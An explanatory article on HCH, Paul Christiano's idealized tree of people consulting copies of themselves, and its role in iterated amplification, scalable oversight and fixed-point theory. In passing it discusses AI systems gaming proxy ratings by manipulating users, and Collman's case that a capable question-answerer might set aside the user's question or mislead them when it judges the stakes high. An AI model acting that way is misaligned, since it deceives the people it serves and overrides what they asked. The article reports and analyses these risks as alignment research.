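# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH): an idealized tree of people consulting copies of themselves

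## The basic idea: one person, many copies, one question

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, named it in January 2016. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any further question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. Since each copy of the person can ask further questions, the result is a tree of copies, each working on a small part of the original question. Alignment researchers mostly use the tree to think about a training method called iterated amplification, because it describes what that method would produce if everything went right.

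### Questions too big to judge

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. In the game of Go, a program can supply this signal by counting the score. For photographs, a person can supply it by labeling them correctly. When people can't demonstrate a task, they can often still judge an attempt at it. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that none of these methods works for some tasks, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Such tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough of what is going on to judge an AI system's performance.

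One option is to wait for results. If an AI system sets economic policy, people can measure growth some years later, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly. Another option is to train on a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues worry that a system under strong pressure to raise that number might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

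In a 2018 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they reject it for that reason, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done for them.

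Better models have not removed the difficulty. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the human judge as fast becoming the weak link in oversight. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, from tasks chosen because both people and models make mistakes on them. On the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, panels of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help, while panels who could see up to three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't establish that seeing the answers lowered accuracy, but it is a reason to doubt that showing people a model's suggestions is enough.

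Christiano's approach is to break questions into smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), this requires that a person who can't do the whole task can still identify the smaller parts of a piece of it, and can do very small pieces alone. To defend a network of servers and routers, for instance, someone might consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two could interact. After enough of these divisions, the question is only whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

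### Hugh and his machine

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers a question Q "by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer question Q", and the Hugh it imitates can also use the machine. Christiano first posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong on 25 November 2018.

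That last condition matters most, and Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the text, introduces it in two steps. In the first, the machine imitates a person who works alone. This gives Hugh, in effect, a tireless colleague exactly as able as himself, which is useful but limited. In the second, the imitated person can also consult a question-answering machine, which itself imitates a person with a machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on with no fixed end. The name has the same structure, since its final H stands for "HCH".

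H is the person the machine copies, together with the instructions that person follows. A node is one copy of H working on one question. The root is the copy who has the original question, and a leaf is a copy who answers without consulting anyone. A call is an exchange in which a node sends a question to a new copy and gets an answer back.

The tree and its number of levels result from the calls H chooses to make; the definition mentions neither. If H makes three calls, the root has three copies below it. If one of those copies makes two calls of its own, the tree gains another level only below that copy. In the simplest version, each copy receives a question in words and returns an answer in words, knowing nothing about the rest of the tree.

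### Multiplying 351 by 5019

Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can split up hard questions, illustrates the idea with a multiplication problem. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, H is a worker with fifteen minutes, and the question is "What is 351 × 5019?" Each copy of H has a workspace for the question, any sub-questions the copy asks, their answers, and a reply.

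The root splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and makes three calls. Suppose that the copy working on 300 × 5019 finds even this awkward, and makes a call of its own to get 3 × 5019. The whole computation then takes five copies of H:

| Copy of H | Question in the workspace | Answers from below | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,505,700; 250,950; 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| Below the root | What is 300 × 5019? | 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
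| Below the root (leaf) | What is 50 × 5019? | none | 250,950 |
| Below the root (leaf) | What is 1 × 5019? | none | 5,019 |
| Below the copy on 300 × 5019 (leaf) | What is 3 × 5019? | none | 15,057 |

The copy asked for 50 × 5019 halves 501,900 and replies, without knowing that the larger problem involves 351. The root receives three numbers and adds them, without learning that another copy multiplied 5019 by 3. No copy does anything harder than a short multiplication or a sum, and the product is correct because the root chose sub-questions whose answers it knew how to combine.

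The answer also comes out right because every copy below the root was right. Ought warns that a wrong reply from a copy in the middle can spoil the final answer if the copies who use it aren't careful. If the leaf working on 3 × 5019 had replied 15,067, the copy above would have reported 1,506,700, and the root would have answered 1,762,669, which is 1,000 too high. A careful root could catch this without redoing the work. Since 351 is divisible by 9, the digits of the product must add up to a multiple of 9, but the digits of 1,762,669 add up to 37. So the result depends a good deal on whether H is in the habit of checking.

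### Who does the work?

Richard Kennaway, a commenter on Christiano's post, could not see how the process gets started. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then the simulated Hugh, being a perfect imitation, must do the same, and so must the one below him. If the real Hugh does not ask the machine, it goes unused. Kennaway also asked, if the chain does stop at some level n, what difference between the Hugh at that level and the one just above lets him act differently, and whether he knows which level he is on.

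Vaniver, another commenter, agreed that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. But Hugh can instead answer the questions he is able to answer, split the ones that are too complicated, and send each part down separately. The copy at the bottom then has the same habits as the copy at the top, and he stops because his question is easier. In the multiplication example, the copy who works out 3 × 5019 can do it in his head, without needing to know that he is two levels down.

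Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture. The Hugh at the root can't prove it but sees that he could with three lemmas (smaller results to build on), so he asks for each of them. The copy working on the first lemma is also stuck and asks for three smaller lemmas. One level down, a copy finds his lemma easy and writes out the proof. Each copy returns a proof, a disproof or an admission of failure to the copy who asked, who then either draws a conclusion or asks for more. The procedure is wasteful, since copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it. It can also loop if a question leads back to itself, so Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send each question with a record of the questions that led to it.

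Kennaway replied that Hugh must then consult the machine only about questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-defined sense. He still doubted that this gains much, because he thought unaided Hugh would have reached the same answer and the machine would at best get there faster.

He is right about the multiplication, which anybody can do alone with a pencil. For larger questions, the main benefit of the tree is speed. If every copy makes ten calls, there are a million copies on the sixth level below the root, and at fifteen minutes each they put in 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. No single Hugh is going to do that much work, and in the tree no copy has to work for more than fifteen minutes. It is less clear that the answers would be the same. A Hugh who worked for a century would remember, at least roughly, what he had already tried, whereas each copy starts fresh with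 one question and whatever its wording conveys.

### Amplification and distillation

Short jobs matter because a trained model can take them over. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person H who answers a question with access to a model M. In this step, called amplification, H splits the question, M answers the parts, and H combines the answers. In the next step, distillation, engineers train M to produce by itself the answer that H and M produced together. H then gets the improved model as an assistant, and the two steps repeat. When the training is plain imitation, Hubinger calls the procedure imitative amplification.

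In the arithmetic example, M's first replies are random, so H ignores them and answers only questions a person can answer alone, such as 3 × 5019. M learns to give those answers. In a later round, H gets 300 × 5019, asks M for 3 × 5019, and puts two zeros on the end. M then learns to answer questions of that size, and eventually H can answer 351 × 5019 with three calls to M. H splits questions by only one step at a time, and the whole tree never exists at once. Even so, according to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would do. The model doesn't have to follow the team's steps, because training rewards it only for matching the answers.

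HCH is a definition to reason about, and nobody proposes to build it. Christiano calls it an "inaccessible ideal", and Rafael Harth, commenting on the post, gave two reasons why it is unattainable. There are not infinitely many copies of any person, and each time a copy consults the machine, time would have to stop for him until everyone below him had finished. Researchers can use the definition to ask whether the answers from such a tree would be any good, separately from whether a real training process would get close to them.

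### How the idea developed

Christiano described the idea before it was called HCH. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* contains his earlier definition of "considered judgment" as the answers a person would give if they could consult their own considered answers to every related question. The post of 29 January 2016 mentions many previous variants and introduces "HCH" as a handier label. It credits "Eliezer" (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) with suggesting a recursive acronym.

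The next version, strong HCH, lets copies send each other more than plain text, including pointers, which are short labels that stand for data or for other copies. Christiano then built meta-execution on top of strong HCH. In meta-execution, the copies work out what step an agent facing the original question should take next, instead of facing the question directly themselves.

On 22 October 2018 OpenAI announced the first experiments with iterated amplification. They covered five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, and used a hand-written program in place of H. That autumn Christiano also collected his posts on the method into a sequence, *Iterated Amplification*. HCH appears there under "Basic intuition", before the posts that describe the scheme. Christiano writes in the introduction that these intuitions may be more important than the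 scheme, although they are considerably more informal.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the method in a survey of ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger AI system. It describes the method much as OpenAI did in 2018, as a way to build a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

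## What HCH is meant to idealize

HCH grew out of an attempt to define the "right" answer to a question. In his Arbital text on considered judgment, Christiano writes that if a function J returned the right answer to every question, he could build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and then does it. But nobody has such a function or has settled what makes an answer right. Christiano proposed picking a person and counting as right whatever that person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves.

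Christiano had tried something similar in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which specified a goal for an AI system using what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. This means describing a process that would work out what is valuable, instead of listing valuable things. Christiano didn't think his version solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously end terribly. The goal was defined by what was in effect a program that would output the value of an outcome if somebody ran it for an extremely long time. He later worried that an AI system might be able to acquire power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the definition relied on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones. Considered judgment, by contrast, starts from an ordinary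 person with a few days available.

### A few days, a computer and an oracle

The answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to many others. How long a flight takes, for example, depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew. The crew's competence depends on each member's competence, which depends in turn on their psychology. Knowing the right answers to all these questions in advance would help, so Christiano's definition gives H, the person answering, an oracle to consult. H receives a question Q and spends a few days on it, using all the normal means, such as reasoning, writing programs, running experiments and talking to a friend. H can also ask the oracle any other question and immediately get H's own considered judgment about it, which is whatever H would have concluded after the same few days with that question in place of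 Q.

Christiano makes this exact by fixing a particular computer and treating questions and answers as files of at most one gigabyte. The oracle is a function J that maps each question file to an answer file. H reads a question file Q at the computer, calls J as often as he likes, and then writes an answer file A. Everything else about H and his surroundings stays the same each time, so A depends only on Q and J. R[J] is the function that maps each question to the answer H writes when J is the oracle.

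J can be any function, good or bad. Suppose J₀ replies "I don't know" to everything. Then R[J₀] gives the answers H reaches alone after a few days of work. If R[J₀] becomes the oracle, R[R[J₀]] gives the answers he reaches with help from copies of himself who each worked alone. Christiano thinks of R[J] as an improved version of J, because H can always ask J and should therefore do at least as well. But the improvement is only as reliable as H, who could ignore or misunderstand a good oracle.

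A function J reflects H's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that J answers every question as H would after days of work with access to J. Christiano calls this state reflective equilibrium, since more reflection of the same kind changes nothing. He cites a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one such J exists, provided that answers can be random.

The philosopher John Rawls introduced the phrase "reflective equilibrium" for a method in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method begins with moral judgments that people make in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, and then looks for general principles to fit them. Rawls also calls these judgments "considered", and according to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, he defines them as the ones most likely to show our moral capacities undistorted. So Rawls's method starts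 from considered judgments, while in Christiano's definition they are the result. Philosophers also tend to treat the equilibrium as provisional, because a new argument can upset it. But the equation J = R[J] either holds or doesn't for a given person and a given few days. It can hold even if there is an excellent argument against one of J's answers, as long as H never encounters it.

### Why the answers might be good

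An equilibrium can therefore be bad. Christiano is optimistic because he thinks H has at least one good strategy for using the oracle and can find it.

The first example is chess. H wants to know whether White, who is to move, can force a win from some position. He goes through White's legal moves and asks J about each resulting position. White can force a win if, and only if, at least one of those positions is winning for White. When it is Black's turn, H checks that White wins after every possible move, and he recognizes checkmate without help. If J is right about all the positions one move later, R[J] is right about this one. Correct answers spread backwards from finished games to the opening, so H's considered judgment about chess can be perfect even if he plays badly. Games that repeat positions need extra care, because the chain of questions might never end.

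A question such as how best to get to the moon is harder to divide, but H can use brute force. He splits all possible proposals into two groups, asks J for the best in each, and compares the two winners. He can group them sensibly, such as by energy source, or crudely, such as by the first letter of the proposal. With a million proposals, it takes about twenty rounds of halving to get down to one proposal per copy, and no copy compares more than two. To find the best plan, H only needs to tell reliably which of two plans is better.

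This is still a lot to expect of H, because the winner among a million proposals has won about twenty comparisons and may have won them by being persuasive. Christiano recognizes the danger but replies that H can take many precautions, such as asking whether reading an answer is likely to lead him into a mistake, repeating a comparison in a different way, or dividing the work more finely. Christiano compares this to computing with parts that sometimes fail, which works if the checks remove errors faster than they introduce new ones. He thinks a careful H could manage this, but calls that an intuition.

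H can also ask how to approach the question, how to weigh the evidence, and what he has overlooked. Christiano expects such questions to substitute for much of what people normally get from intellectual progress. He thinks that H, given our observations of the world, could consider every possible theory, think through each consideration in unlimited detail, and arrive at physics as good as today's. This is the least supported of his claims. The chess strategy has a proof by induction, but there is no comparable argument that a person who asks himself for better methods will get them.

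Long computations are easier. Suppose a program runs for a billion steps and never needs more than a gigabyte of memory. H carries out one step, writes the program's new state into a question, and asks J for the result from there. The copy who receives the question does the same. The answer comes back up a chain of a billion copies, none of whom did more than one step or had to remember anything, because each question contains the program's current state.

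Consulting more copies doesn't supply missing facts, because every copy starts with the same knowledge. H can say exactly how much Mars weighs only if he already knows enough to work it out or can collect the information within his few days. Christiano isn't sure that this is a drawback for the use he has in mind. If a machine queries H about what to do and a crucial fact is missing, H can reply that it should run an experiment. That reply is right under any definition, because the machine doesn't have the result either.

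### Enlightened judgment, long thought or a large organisation

Christiano named HCH in 2016 and called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". In another version of the text, he adds that it is "a pretty problematic model". Other researchers describe HCH as a stand-in for one person thinking for a very long time, or as an enormous organisation staffed by copies of that person. It matters whether these descriptions agree, because most people would rather rely on their own judgment after long thought than on a bureaucracy.

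John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned the comparison between HCH and long thought in the comments on Ajeya Cotra's post about how people can train a model that knows more than they do. He compared the trainers to a business owner who needs a contract and has to rely on a lawyer. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract. Rohin Shah, another researcher, suggested that the ordinary owner might do as well after a year of studying the relevant law, and that iterated amplification could provide something like that year. Wentworth objected that amplification provides more people, not more time for one person, and Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. Wentworth then asked where the idea had come from, since he saw no reason to expect a tree of copies to give the benefits of long thought.

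Shah guessed that he had picked it up from giant comment threads between Christiano and others. Adam Shimi, a researcher interested in how alignment research works, pointed to the text on considered judgment, in which a person spends a few days on a question. That text is weak support, because the few days limit what each copy does, and the power comes from the oracle. Christiano provided better evidence when he joined the thread and said this was what he had in mind, if all goes well. He added that nobody knows whether it will. He also didn't think it was clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and he regards HCH as one way to define the phrase.

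Cotra illustrated the intuition with buying a house. A person with unlimited time could visit every neighborhood in every city they would consider and check each for things such as safety, price and things to do. An army of clones could do the same checks at once. Some clones would combine the reports on one neighborhood into an overall judgment, and others would compare neighborhoods in pairs until one was left. Wentworth replied that this assumes problems factor, meaning they divide into parts that separate people can work on. Cotra agreed, and said that for alignment the question that has to factor is how good an AI system's proposed action is. Shah reduced the claim further, saying that the argument for safety needs only a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found this more sensible, and the two agreed that the tree is not structurally equivalent to a person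 thinking for a long time.

House-hunting suits the tree because a copy can judge the safety of one neighborhood without knowing the price of another. Other work changes the person who does it. Someone who has studied contracts for a year reads the next one differently and couldn't fully explain why in a note, which is all a copy in the tree can pass on. However, a person who thought alone for centuries might get stuck on a bad idea or come to want different things. Christiano pointed out that alignment isn't automatic in HCH, and that it wouldn't be automatic for a human who lived 10,000 years either. The copies in HCH at least start with the same values and stop soon afterwards, so any drift has to happen through their messages.

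Wentworth describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He has worked in and around organisations that were trying to grow, and he thinks large organisations do badly because it is hard to find good ways to divide a problem and because a manager who doesn't know a field can't tell whose work in it is good. He doesn't blame rigid orders or selfishness, since in his experience junior staff have a good deal of freedom and most of them mean well. Staffing the organisation with copies of one person would remove conflicting interests but would solve neither of the problems he identifies.

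Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, thought the analogy unfair. He argued that an HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking and would then look more like science, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing one another. The root could pass the question unchanged to such a community instead of risking a bad division. Collman also imagined H as a hand-picked team with good tools. Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that a question written in English only approximates what the person wants to know, and that if H can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake, H's copies can't either. He considered a simulation of a person reflecting for a long time special because it does as well as that person would have done anyway. In his view, any other arrangement needs its own argument that it won't ask the wrong questions or overlook something. If he is right, proving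 that HCH works like a well-run organisation would not show that it does as well as a person thinking for a long time.

"Enlightened judgment" is a standard, which long thought or a good organisation might or might not meet. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has argued that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they can lead to different values, and that the facts don't determine which way is correct. Christiano largely agreed in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He called "what an idealized version of me would judge good" a useful heuristic that doesn't really work as a definition, and he recommended idealizing in small steps, each of which approves the next. He also noted that a person has conflicting desires, and that different procedures could balance them differently. HCH is one such procedure, with particular instructions and a particular number of days. If it gave one answer and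 a year of thought gave another, the method used to reach each answer wouldn't be enough to show which was the enlightened one.

### Three ways of studying HCH

Shimi thinks people often talk past each other about HCH because they are asking different kinds of question. He first sets aside the idea that HCH explains enlightened judgment the way a theory explains lightning, because enlightened judgments don't occur in the world, so nobody can check the explanation against them.

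HCH can instead be a philosophical abstraction that cleans up loose intuitions about enlightened judgment, such as that it should draw on many perspectives and change only when new information comes in. Shimi borrows a test from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which favors abstractions that are simple and agree with intuition where intuition seems reliable. An abstraction that doesn't fit every intuition can still be useful if it fits those that matter for aligning a question-answering machine.

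People who want to build something treat HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme. They assume its answers would be the ones we want and ask how closely a real program can approximate it and what that would require. Shimi places Ought's experiments in this category, including one in which participants evaluated claims about a film review while seeing only one step of the argument. The results of that experiment bear on how capable a real tree of people might be, but not on whether anyone should want the tree's answers.

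Theorists can also study HCH as a model of computation, much as they study Turing machines. They replace the human with a well-defined component, such as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, and work out which problems a tree of such components could solve. Applying the results to a person would require a formal account of what it is to be intelligent, reasonable and cooperative, which Shimi suspects is as hard as formalizing good judgment itself.

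Shimi explains the word "intermediate" by comparing HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. Yudkowsky applies it to humankind as a whole and accepts that the outcome might not match any individual's best decision. In Shimi's view, coherent extrapolated volition clarifies the goal without telling anyone how to build a system that achieves it, whereas HCH provides a procedure to approximate. But the good properties of coherent extrapolated volition are part of its definition, while someone has to argue that HCH has them. Freedom from bias is one such property, since every copy in the tree has H's biases and the tree corrects for them only if H thinks to look for them.

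### Does HCH answer the question?

Collman doubts that an enlightened judgment about a question will even be an answer to it. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* makes this argument about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that choosing his answer would be best for the world. Collman expects a judge who cares about consequences to choose Bob. Bob could have put "4" at the start, but if the length of an answer is limited, that would leave less room for the plan.

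Commenters objected that the judge has read both answers, and can use Bob's plan while declaring Alice the winner. Collman replied that the verdict also trains the systems, so the judge has a reason to reward the kind of answer he wants to see again. Collman's example was people in a burning building who ask when to have lunch. If one debater mentions the fire and the other says one o'clock, few judges would want to encourage the second debater.

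In HCH, H chooses what to write rather than giving a verdict. Collman gives the example of an H who is asked for the capital of France but knows that the output "42" will save the world and any other output will doom it. H would write "42", so a perfect imitation of H would too. More realistically, a user might ask a poor question when an accurate answer to a better one would do a thousand times as much good. An H with the resources of the whole tree may find the better question and answer it instead. Choosing an H of good character is only a partial safeguard because, as Collman points out, what a person would never do today is a poor guide to what they would do with a trillion dollars. H might even mislead the user if he thought the matter was urgent and saw no time to persuade them honestly.

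A philosophy graduate student, whose paper on iterated amplification had prompted these remarks, replied that researchers have a more modest aim. They want a meek assistant that works on whatever they ask, even when they ask the wrong thing, and that they can use to design a better system later. Collman didn't object to such an assistant, but he had seen no argument that the method would produce one. The reason to trust HCH is that it imitates H. An assistant that keeps working on a task H would abandon is not imitating H, so people would need some other reason to trust it. Rules about the output don't help much, because an H who is forbidden to write "42" will look for another way to convey it.

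One commenter questioned whether it is a problem for a machine to ignore a question in order to say something more important. The commenter argued that either ignoring the question is fine, or it is bad and a rational judge would refuse to reward it. Collman replied that ignoring the question would sometimes be correct, and that this causes the problem, because a user who gets an irrelevant reply can no longer treat it as a sign that the system has gone wrong.

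The objection gets stronger as the tree becomes more capable. A copy with fifteen minutes to work out 3 × 5019 has nothing better to write than the product, but a person at the root who can ask the tree what would be most worth saying may well get a reply unrelated to the question. The objection is weakest for Christiano's original question, "What should the machine do?", because the most useful thing to write there is an answer. Collman considers HCH a less clear-cut case than debate, partly because a practical system might amplify an assistant that accepts correction, and arguments about human motives may not apply to such an assistant.

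### A person frozen at one moment

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who studies HCH as a model of computation, raises a different objection, which is that nobody in the tree gets better at the job. He compares HCH with logical induction, a method for forming beliefs about mathematical and other claims and improving them over time. Logical induction works like a market. Many strategies, called traders, bet on claims, and the prices are the system's probabilities. As some claims are settled, the traders who bet well gain influence. The resulting prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which roughly means that no trader can exploit the market without limit. In the variant Demski uses, a trader can also consult the market's own estimates, much as H consults his own considered answers.

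In this comparison, an entire HCH tree, however large, corresponds to one day of trading. Demski calls it a "freeze-frame" because every copy is the same person at the same moment. The equation J = R[J] also leaves the definition without a next step, since HCH consulting HCH is just HCH. Logical induction does continue over time, and a logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. Demski knows of no similar reassurance for HCH.

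He thinks this matters because being the human in HCH is hard. H doesn't automatically know the best strategy for every question, and people learn such strategies with practice. The search for better methods that Christiano described partly replaces practice, since a copy who is stuck can ask how to proceed and may get a method he would not have found alone. But he can judge the method only by thinking about it or trying it within his few days, and the next copy starts without that experience.

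HCH also has an advantage over logical induction, because it needs only H's answers and nobody has to know how he arrives at them. Logical induction requires assumptions about the structure of an agent's beliefs, and Demski doesn't know how to define an improved version of a real human in those terms.

A commenter on Demski's post replied that there are two ways to get better predictions: deliberation, which HCH is about, and trial and error, which logical induction is about. Trial and error works eventually, but it selects for success in the market, which may not be what anybody wanted, and strategies with their own aims can come to dominate. Logical induction's guarantees concern the long run, so such a strategy could still do harm a limited number of times first. The disadvantage of deliberation, in the commenter's words, is "who knows if it works", but it lets the original person's preferences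 shape the result, and a strong enough deliberator may be able to suppress such strategies.

Demski thought this division was too sharp. A person who weighs several hypotheses and shifts belief toward those that predicted well is deliberating, but is also using something like trial and error. He separates the algorithm for logical induction, which runs huge numbers of programs to see which succeed, from the criterion it satisfies, which he regards as a theory of how to revise beliefs rationally. It might be possible to apply that theory to HCH. Demski imagines an H who, by deliberating, eventually notices and repairs any set of beliefs that would lead him to accept bets he is certain to lose, at least when a reasonably fast program could find those bets. He wants to know whether this assumption is enough to prove that HCH has the same kind of trust in its later opinions that logical inductors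 have.

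## When the unbounded tree defines an answer

The definition of HCH is circular, so working out HCH's reply to one question requires already knowing its replies. Christiano expresses this circularity as the equation J = R[J], which requires H to give the same answers as the J he consults. A J that satisfies the equation is a fixed point. HCH has a definite answer to a question only if at least one fixed point exists and all the fixed points agree on that question. Under mild conditions at least one exists, but whether they all agree depends on what H does with the questions he gets.

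### Why a fixed point exists

The theorem Christiano cites is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous function from a compact convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. In the simplest case, a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pen must touch the diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner. Where they meet, the line's height equals its distance from the left edge.

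To apply this to H, we can think of J as a table that gives the probability of each possible answer to every question. Each call draws a new answer from the table, so two copies who ask the same question can get different answers. If there is only one question and the answer is yes or no, the table is a single number p, the probability of "yes", and the set of all possible J's is the interval from 0 to 1.

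The table must be finite to guarantee a fixed point. Christiano's one-gigabyte limit makes it finite, although the number of possible files has about 2.4 billion digits. Suppose instead that an answer could be any whole number, and that H always asked the same question and added one to the reply. No J would work, deterministic or random, because H would always shift the probabilities toward larger numbers. With the limit, H has to do something else once the number no longer fits in the file.

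In this finite setting, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges, as the set of probabilities from 0 to 1 does. Convex means that a mixture of any two possible J's is also a possible J, so J must be allowed to answer randomly. If J had to give the same reply every time, p could only be 0 or 1, and an H who reversed whatever he heard would have no fixed point.

Continuity means that a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in H's. It holds if H can make only a limited number of calls in his few days. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows why in a closely related setting. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways the calls could turn out that lead to a given output. This sum is a polynomial in the probabilities of the replies, and polynomials are continuous.

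An H with unlimited calls could break this condition. Suppose he repeats the question until he hears "yes" and then answers "no", and answers "yes" only if he never hears it. If p is above 0, he is certain to hear "yes" eventually and answer "no", so p would have to be 0. But if p is 0, he answers "yes", so p would have to be 1. If he gives up after ten calls, the equation becomes p = (1 − p)¹⁰, which has a solution at about p = 0.165.

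### Four toy policies

Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine how many fixed points there are. Four simple policies give very different results. The first three are for a yes/no question, and the last is for computing n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n).

| What H does | Equation | Fixed points | Does the chain of copies end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question and repeats the reply | p = p | Every p from 0 to 1 | Never |
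| Asks the same question and reverses the reply | p = 1 − p | p = 0.5 | Never |
| Says "yes" outright 10% of the time, otherwise asks the same question and repeats the reply | p = 0.1 + 0.9p | p = 1 | Yes, with probability 1 |
| Asks for (n − 1)! and multiplies by n, but answers 0! = 1 alone | J(n!) = n × J((n − 1)!) | The correct value of n! | Yes, after n calls |

If H simply relays the question, the result is the infinite tower that Vaniver described. A machine that always replies "yes" satisfies the definition of HCH, as does one that always replies "no" or one that replies "yes" 37% of the time, so knowing exactly how H behaves isn't enough to determine what HCH answers.

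Reversing the reply also produces an endless tower, but the equation now has only one solution, in which H and J each say "yes" half the time. If J said it more often than that, H would say it less often, and vice versa, but the two must have the same odds. So a question can have a unique answer even though no finite tree produces it. The even odds don't reflect any copy's opinion, and H doesn't choose at random.

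If H says "yes" outright one time in ten and otherwise relays the question to another copy, the final answer is always "yes". The chance that the chain is still going after fifty copies is about half a percent, and whoever ends it says "yes". The tree still defines an answer however rarely H answers for himself. If he said "yes" once in a million times, "no" twice in a million times, and otherwise relayed the question, the only fixed point for the probability of "yes" would be p = 1/3. H's rare direct answers therefore determine the result entirely, and if he always relays, the tree defines no answer.

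In the factorial example, H answers 0! without a call, so every fixed point must give 1 there. An H asked for 1! therefore receives 1 from his call and replies 1. The same reasoning fixes 2! as 2, 3! as 6, and so on. A question like this is well-founded, which means that its chain of sub-questions always ends after finitely many steps, even if a wrong reply leads H to ask further questions.

### Fewer than one call on average

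Suppose there is a number m less than 1 such that H makes at most m calls on average, whatever the question and whatever J he consults. Then there is only one fixed point.

To see why, we can count the copies. The root has on average at most m copies directly below it, at most m² two levels down, and at most mⁿ on level n, so the probability that level n has any copies is at most mⁿ. We want to show that any two fixed points, J and J′, are the same. Since J = R[J], we can replace each call to J with a copy of H who consults J, and the probability of every answer stays the same. Doing this n times gives a tree of copies in which only the calls that reach level n go to J. We can build the same tree for J′ and have the copies in both trees make the same random choices. The trees then behave identically unless a call reaches level n, which happens with probability at most mⁿ. So J and J′ differ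 by at most mⁿ in the probability of any answer. With m = 0.9 and n = 100, that is less than 3 in 100,000. Since n can be as large as we like, J and J′ can't differ at all.

The limit is sharp, because under the relay policy H makes exactly one call and every J is a fixed point. The limit applies to each question separately, not to the average over the tree. That average is below one in every finite tree, because a finite tree has one fewer call than it has copies. In the multiplication example, five copies made four calls, or 0.8 each, but the root made three calls on its own question, which is well above the limit.

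When H makes more than one call on average, the tree can fail to define a single answer in a less obvious way than in the relay. Suppose H says "yes" outright 40% of the time, and otherwise asks two copies the same question and says "yes" only if both of them do. He makes 1.2 calls on average, and the probability p that he says "yes" satisfies p = 0.4 + 0.6p². One solution is p = 1, as we would expect, since a copy says "no" only if he has heard it from below. But p = 2/3 is also a solution. The tree ends with probability 2/3. Otherwise it goes on forever, and "no" can come up the tree without any copy having said it first.

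In a useful tree, H has to make more than one call on most questions. Splitting a problem into parts takes at least two calls, and the chess strategy takes one for every legal move. These trees can't satisfy the limit, so they depend on well-founded questions. The same proof still applies, because it only requires the chance of reaching level k to approach zero as k grows. For n!, that chance is zero at every level below n.

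Some of the strategies Christiano suggests for H are well-founded, but others may not be. Repeatedly halving a list of proposals ends when one is left. Passing a program's state from copy to copy ends if the program stops. If the program loops forever, each copy relays whatever he hears, so any output is consistent with what the copies do. When H asks for better methods, a copy who gets the question "How should I approach this?" may sensibly ask how to approach that question. Unless H has a rule for when to stop asking and start working, the chain doesn't end.

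### Harmful fixed points

Having several fixed points matters mainly because some can be bad. Christiano's text on considered judgment contains an example in which an answer V works like a virus, so anyone who reads it answers their own question with V. If H consults J before answering anything, a J that replies V to every question is a fixed point. In a finite tree, someone would have to write V first, but the equation doesn't require this.

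Christiano thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely, because H can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't respond to them with a complicated virus. It also isn't clear that any text has this power over people. He takes milder cases more seriously. Some answers could more plausibly have unexpected effects when H searches through huge numbers of possible answers, or when questions depend on each other in a circle. Those effects could spread through related questions even if no answer copies itself exactly.

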